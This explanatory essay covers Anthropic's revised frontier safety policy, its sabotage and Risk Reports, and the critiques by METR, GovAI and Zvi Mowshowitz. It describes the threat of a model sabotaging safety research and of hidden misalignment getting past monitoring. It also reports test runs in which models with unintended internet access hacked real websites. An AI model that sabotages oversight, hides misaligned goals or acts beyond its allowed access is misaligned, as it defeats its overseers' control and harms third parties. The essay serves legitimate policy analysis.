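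Anthropic's main argument for loosening its commitments was that it could not keep the world safe alone. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to implement some of the stronger safeguards. RAND described its highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time such measures became necessary, but found that American federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

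None of this affects the number of documents. A company that cannot protect its models from the strongest states could still say so in a separate Safeguards Report.

The argument about acting alone also doesn't fully explain the change, because the 2024 policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI points out that the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it could lower if others did not adopt them. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if others adopt strong ones or if it has a clear lead, so it no longer needs to invoke an exception to proceed with weaker safeguards.

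### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had already tried covering capabilities, safeguards and overall risk in one document. After its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy.

Sabotage here means a model tampering with an organisation's systems, to which it has access, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. This threat is awkward to divide between a capability report and a safeguards report, because it depends on what the model is inclined to do, which is neither a capability nor a safeguard.

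In its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its experience with earlier models gave it little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model could not undermine those tests and had limited ability to reason without writing anything down or to carry out long tasks. The evidence about the model's behaviour therefore depended on findings about its capabilities, and a reader who received the two in separate reports would have had to combine them to follow the argument.

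Anthropic rated the risk as "very low but not negligible" in the sabotage report. The first Risk Report, which is longer, has the same rating and an almost identical summary of the evidence, so Anthropic probably modeled it on the sabotage report.

METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the report and reviewed both the February version and a revised one from March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but could have added more analysis in places.

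For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal team all the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This check is valuable because a company could otherwise hide a weak step in its argument by redacting it.

### The first Risk Report

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from each of its four priority threats was low or very low. Its analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

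| Threat | Finding about the model | Safeguards listed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | No sign of dangerous, consistent goals; limited ability to deceive | Monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Far from able to automate everything that research requires | Monitoring of research abilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
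| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | High levels of knowledge | Classifiers, bug bounties, vetting of exempt users, protection of weights | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The separate headings are useful because the ratings depend on different kinds of evidence. The low rating for known weapons depends mostly on safeguards, since the model has the relevant knowledge. For automated research and new weapons, the listed safeguards mainly detect when a model has become more dangerous and would do little to limit the harm. Those two ratings therefore depend almost entirely on the finding that the model is not capable enough, as a Capability Report did.

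Anthropic judged that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it counted included useful applications of AI, making safety practices feasible for others to adopt, and informing the world about the technology. The 2024 policy did not require it to write down such a judgement. But the company is assessing the value of its own existence, so outside readers have good reason to trust this judgement less than the test results.

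Anthropic withheld one whole appendix from the public version, including its title, so readers cannot tell what it was about.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research, which took up about five of the report's more than 100 pages. Anthropic gave METR additional private material. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

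One of the main problems was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably.

METR's other objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. If AI made progress 50% faster while people still did the most difficult parts, eighteen months of progress would take a year, even though the model could not replace a single researcher. Showing that a model is far from full automation does not rule out such acceleration.

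METR reached the same verdict in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Rejecting the argument does not mean METR found the risk to be high. Anthropic's 2024 policy made this kind of criticism almost impossible, since the company promised outsiders only summaries of its reports. But the criticism came too late to affect the original report, because METR published its first review more than ten weeks after Anthropic published the rating.

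### Four revisions in less than five months

Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic narrowed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make them. It now covers only models that could replace the scarce experts (perhaps a few hundred worldwide) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need.

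The threshold for automated research was harder to define, and Anthropic revised it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Under version 3.4, from July, a model passes the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also passes if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

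As in the 2024 policy, doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic now compares progress both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

A large contribution from AI is not enough to cross this threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the speed of research. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress might continue at a steady rate. The threshold is reasonable if the aim is to catch runaway acceleration, but it would be a poor measure of how much the company depends on its models.

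The definition also affects who checks Anthropic's work, because the rule for outside review now amounts to this:

**Outside review required = (a model is past the automated-research threshold AND the public report is significantly redacted) OR the Trust requests a review**

The rule sets strong terms for any review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, and they can publish their criticisms. But the threshold is narrower, so the first mandatory review may come later.

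Anthropic also loosened some of its internal checks. It had promised comments from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0, but promises only internal feedback in version 3.4. Version 3.4 also requires it to share the full report with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance, because some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for each.

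### The second Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report described the company's models and activities as of 15 July, since version 3.4 allows a gap of up to 30 days between the date a report describes and its publication.

Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, its new name for the sabotage threat, from very low to low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through the argument in detail. Anthropic distinguishes between misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, it breaks the risk down as follows:

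**Risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

Anthropic then adds up the three results. This is the clearest example of what a combined document makes possible, because one calculation includes both the danger and the safeguards meant to reduce it. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, since no one can measure the quantities in it.

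He also points out that the quantities can depend on one another. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of widespread hidden misalignment, and that monitoring normally prevents 90% of the harm. Multiplying the 1% chance by the 10% of harm that isn't prevented gives 0.1%. But if the misalignment has stayed hidden, the monitoring has already missed it and might prevent almost none of the harm, in which case the result would be close to 1%, about ten times as high.

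Anthropic acknowledged a similar weakness in its argument, which assumes that the models are not good at acting covertly. Many of the company's other claims would fail if that assumption were wrong. Mowshowitz was also sceptical that the company would notice a problem, because it had failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended access to the internet. In three cases, the models hacked real websites.

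The report also revealed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. A system card for a public release might not have mentioned it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

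The change in the rating for automated research is less clear. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the blog rud.is, says the rating "stays at" low, but Anthropic had called this risk very low in February. If the August rating is low, this rating also went up.

The most embarrassing disclosure was a gap in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Anthropic didn't know about the gap in February, when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, and it later revised that rating. A separate Safeguards Report would probably have contained the same mistake, since staff can't report a gap they haven't noticed. But Anthropic has to revisit the subject every few months, which gave it an occasion to correct the mistake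 publicly.

### A report that does not stop a release

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet. The Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report, and he thought it should at least ask for one next time. He also found it odd that the company did not count cyberattacks among the main threats.

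GovAI also reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first, but viewed it more favourably after studying the policy. It valued the coverage of internal models and the explanations of why Anthropic had decided to go ahead, which no other frontier company provided in a structured way. It also preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

However, GovAI thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the 2024 policy, at least on paper, Anthropic could not release a model unless staff showed that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic can now publish a report that describes a high risk, argue that the benefits are greater, and go ahead with the release. GovAI expects this to attract much less attention than pausing or breaking a promise to pause would.

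A commitment to pause is meant to make the decision depend less on what a company's executives want at the time. Anthropic would reply that it remains free to pause, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but a company always has that freedom, with or without a commitment.

GovAI suggested a compromise in which the board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could have adopted this rule along with the Risk Report. It would not have required a fixed list of safeguards, but someone other than the chief executive would have had to agree to the release.

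GovAI warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and usually decides what to redact. Publishing the whole argument makes its assessment easier to check, as METR showed, but Anthropic does not have to change its rating when a reviewer disagrees.

Mowshowitz was more concerned about the changes to the thresholds. He expected companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the wording didn't cover it. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made good release decisions so far, but he wanted them to sometimes honour a threshold even when they thought it should not count, because otherwise it isn't much of a commitment.

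### Legal reporting duties

Companies have some legal reason to cover capabilities and safeguards in one document. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company describes its assessment of a model's risks and its measures against them in a Safety and Security Model Report. The code also calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review, according to CIO Dive. California's SB 53 requires a Transparency Report. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI treats the Transparency Report and the EU Model Report as the same document.

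GovAI considers the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with the European reports and with the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires. But Anthropic did not give these laws as its reason for merging its two earlier reports. It says a Risk Report may meet some legal requirements but was not designed to meet them all, and Anthropic covers the rest in separate documents.

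OpenAI's legal framework requires the company, when it accepts a model's risks, to record why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. OpenAI's description of the two internal reports lacks this useful requirement. If the company has reason to think the justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, it reassesses the risks and updates the European report as appropriate. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

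A company can still use two reports internally. The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention OpenAI's Capabilities Reports or Safeguards Reports, but OpenAI said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework, which requires both, "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI was still using at least the Safeguards Report in September 2026, when it published a summary of the one for Astra.

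The legal and internal reports also define harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have to address a risk in its report to regulators that is too small for the two reports its own leaders use.
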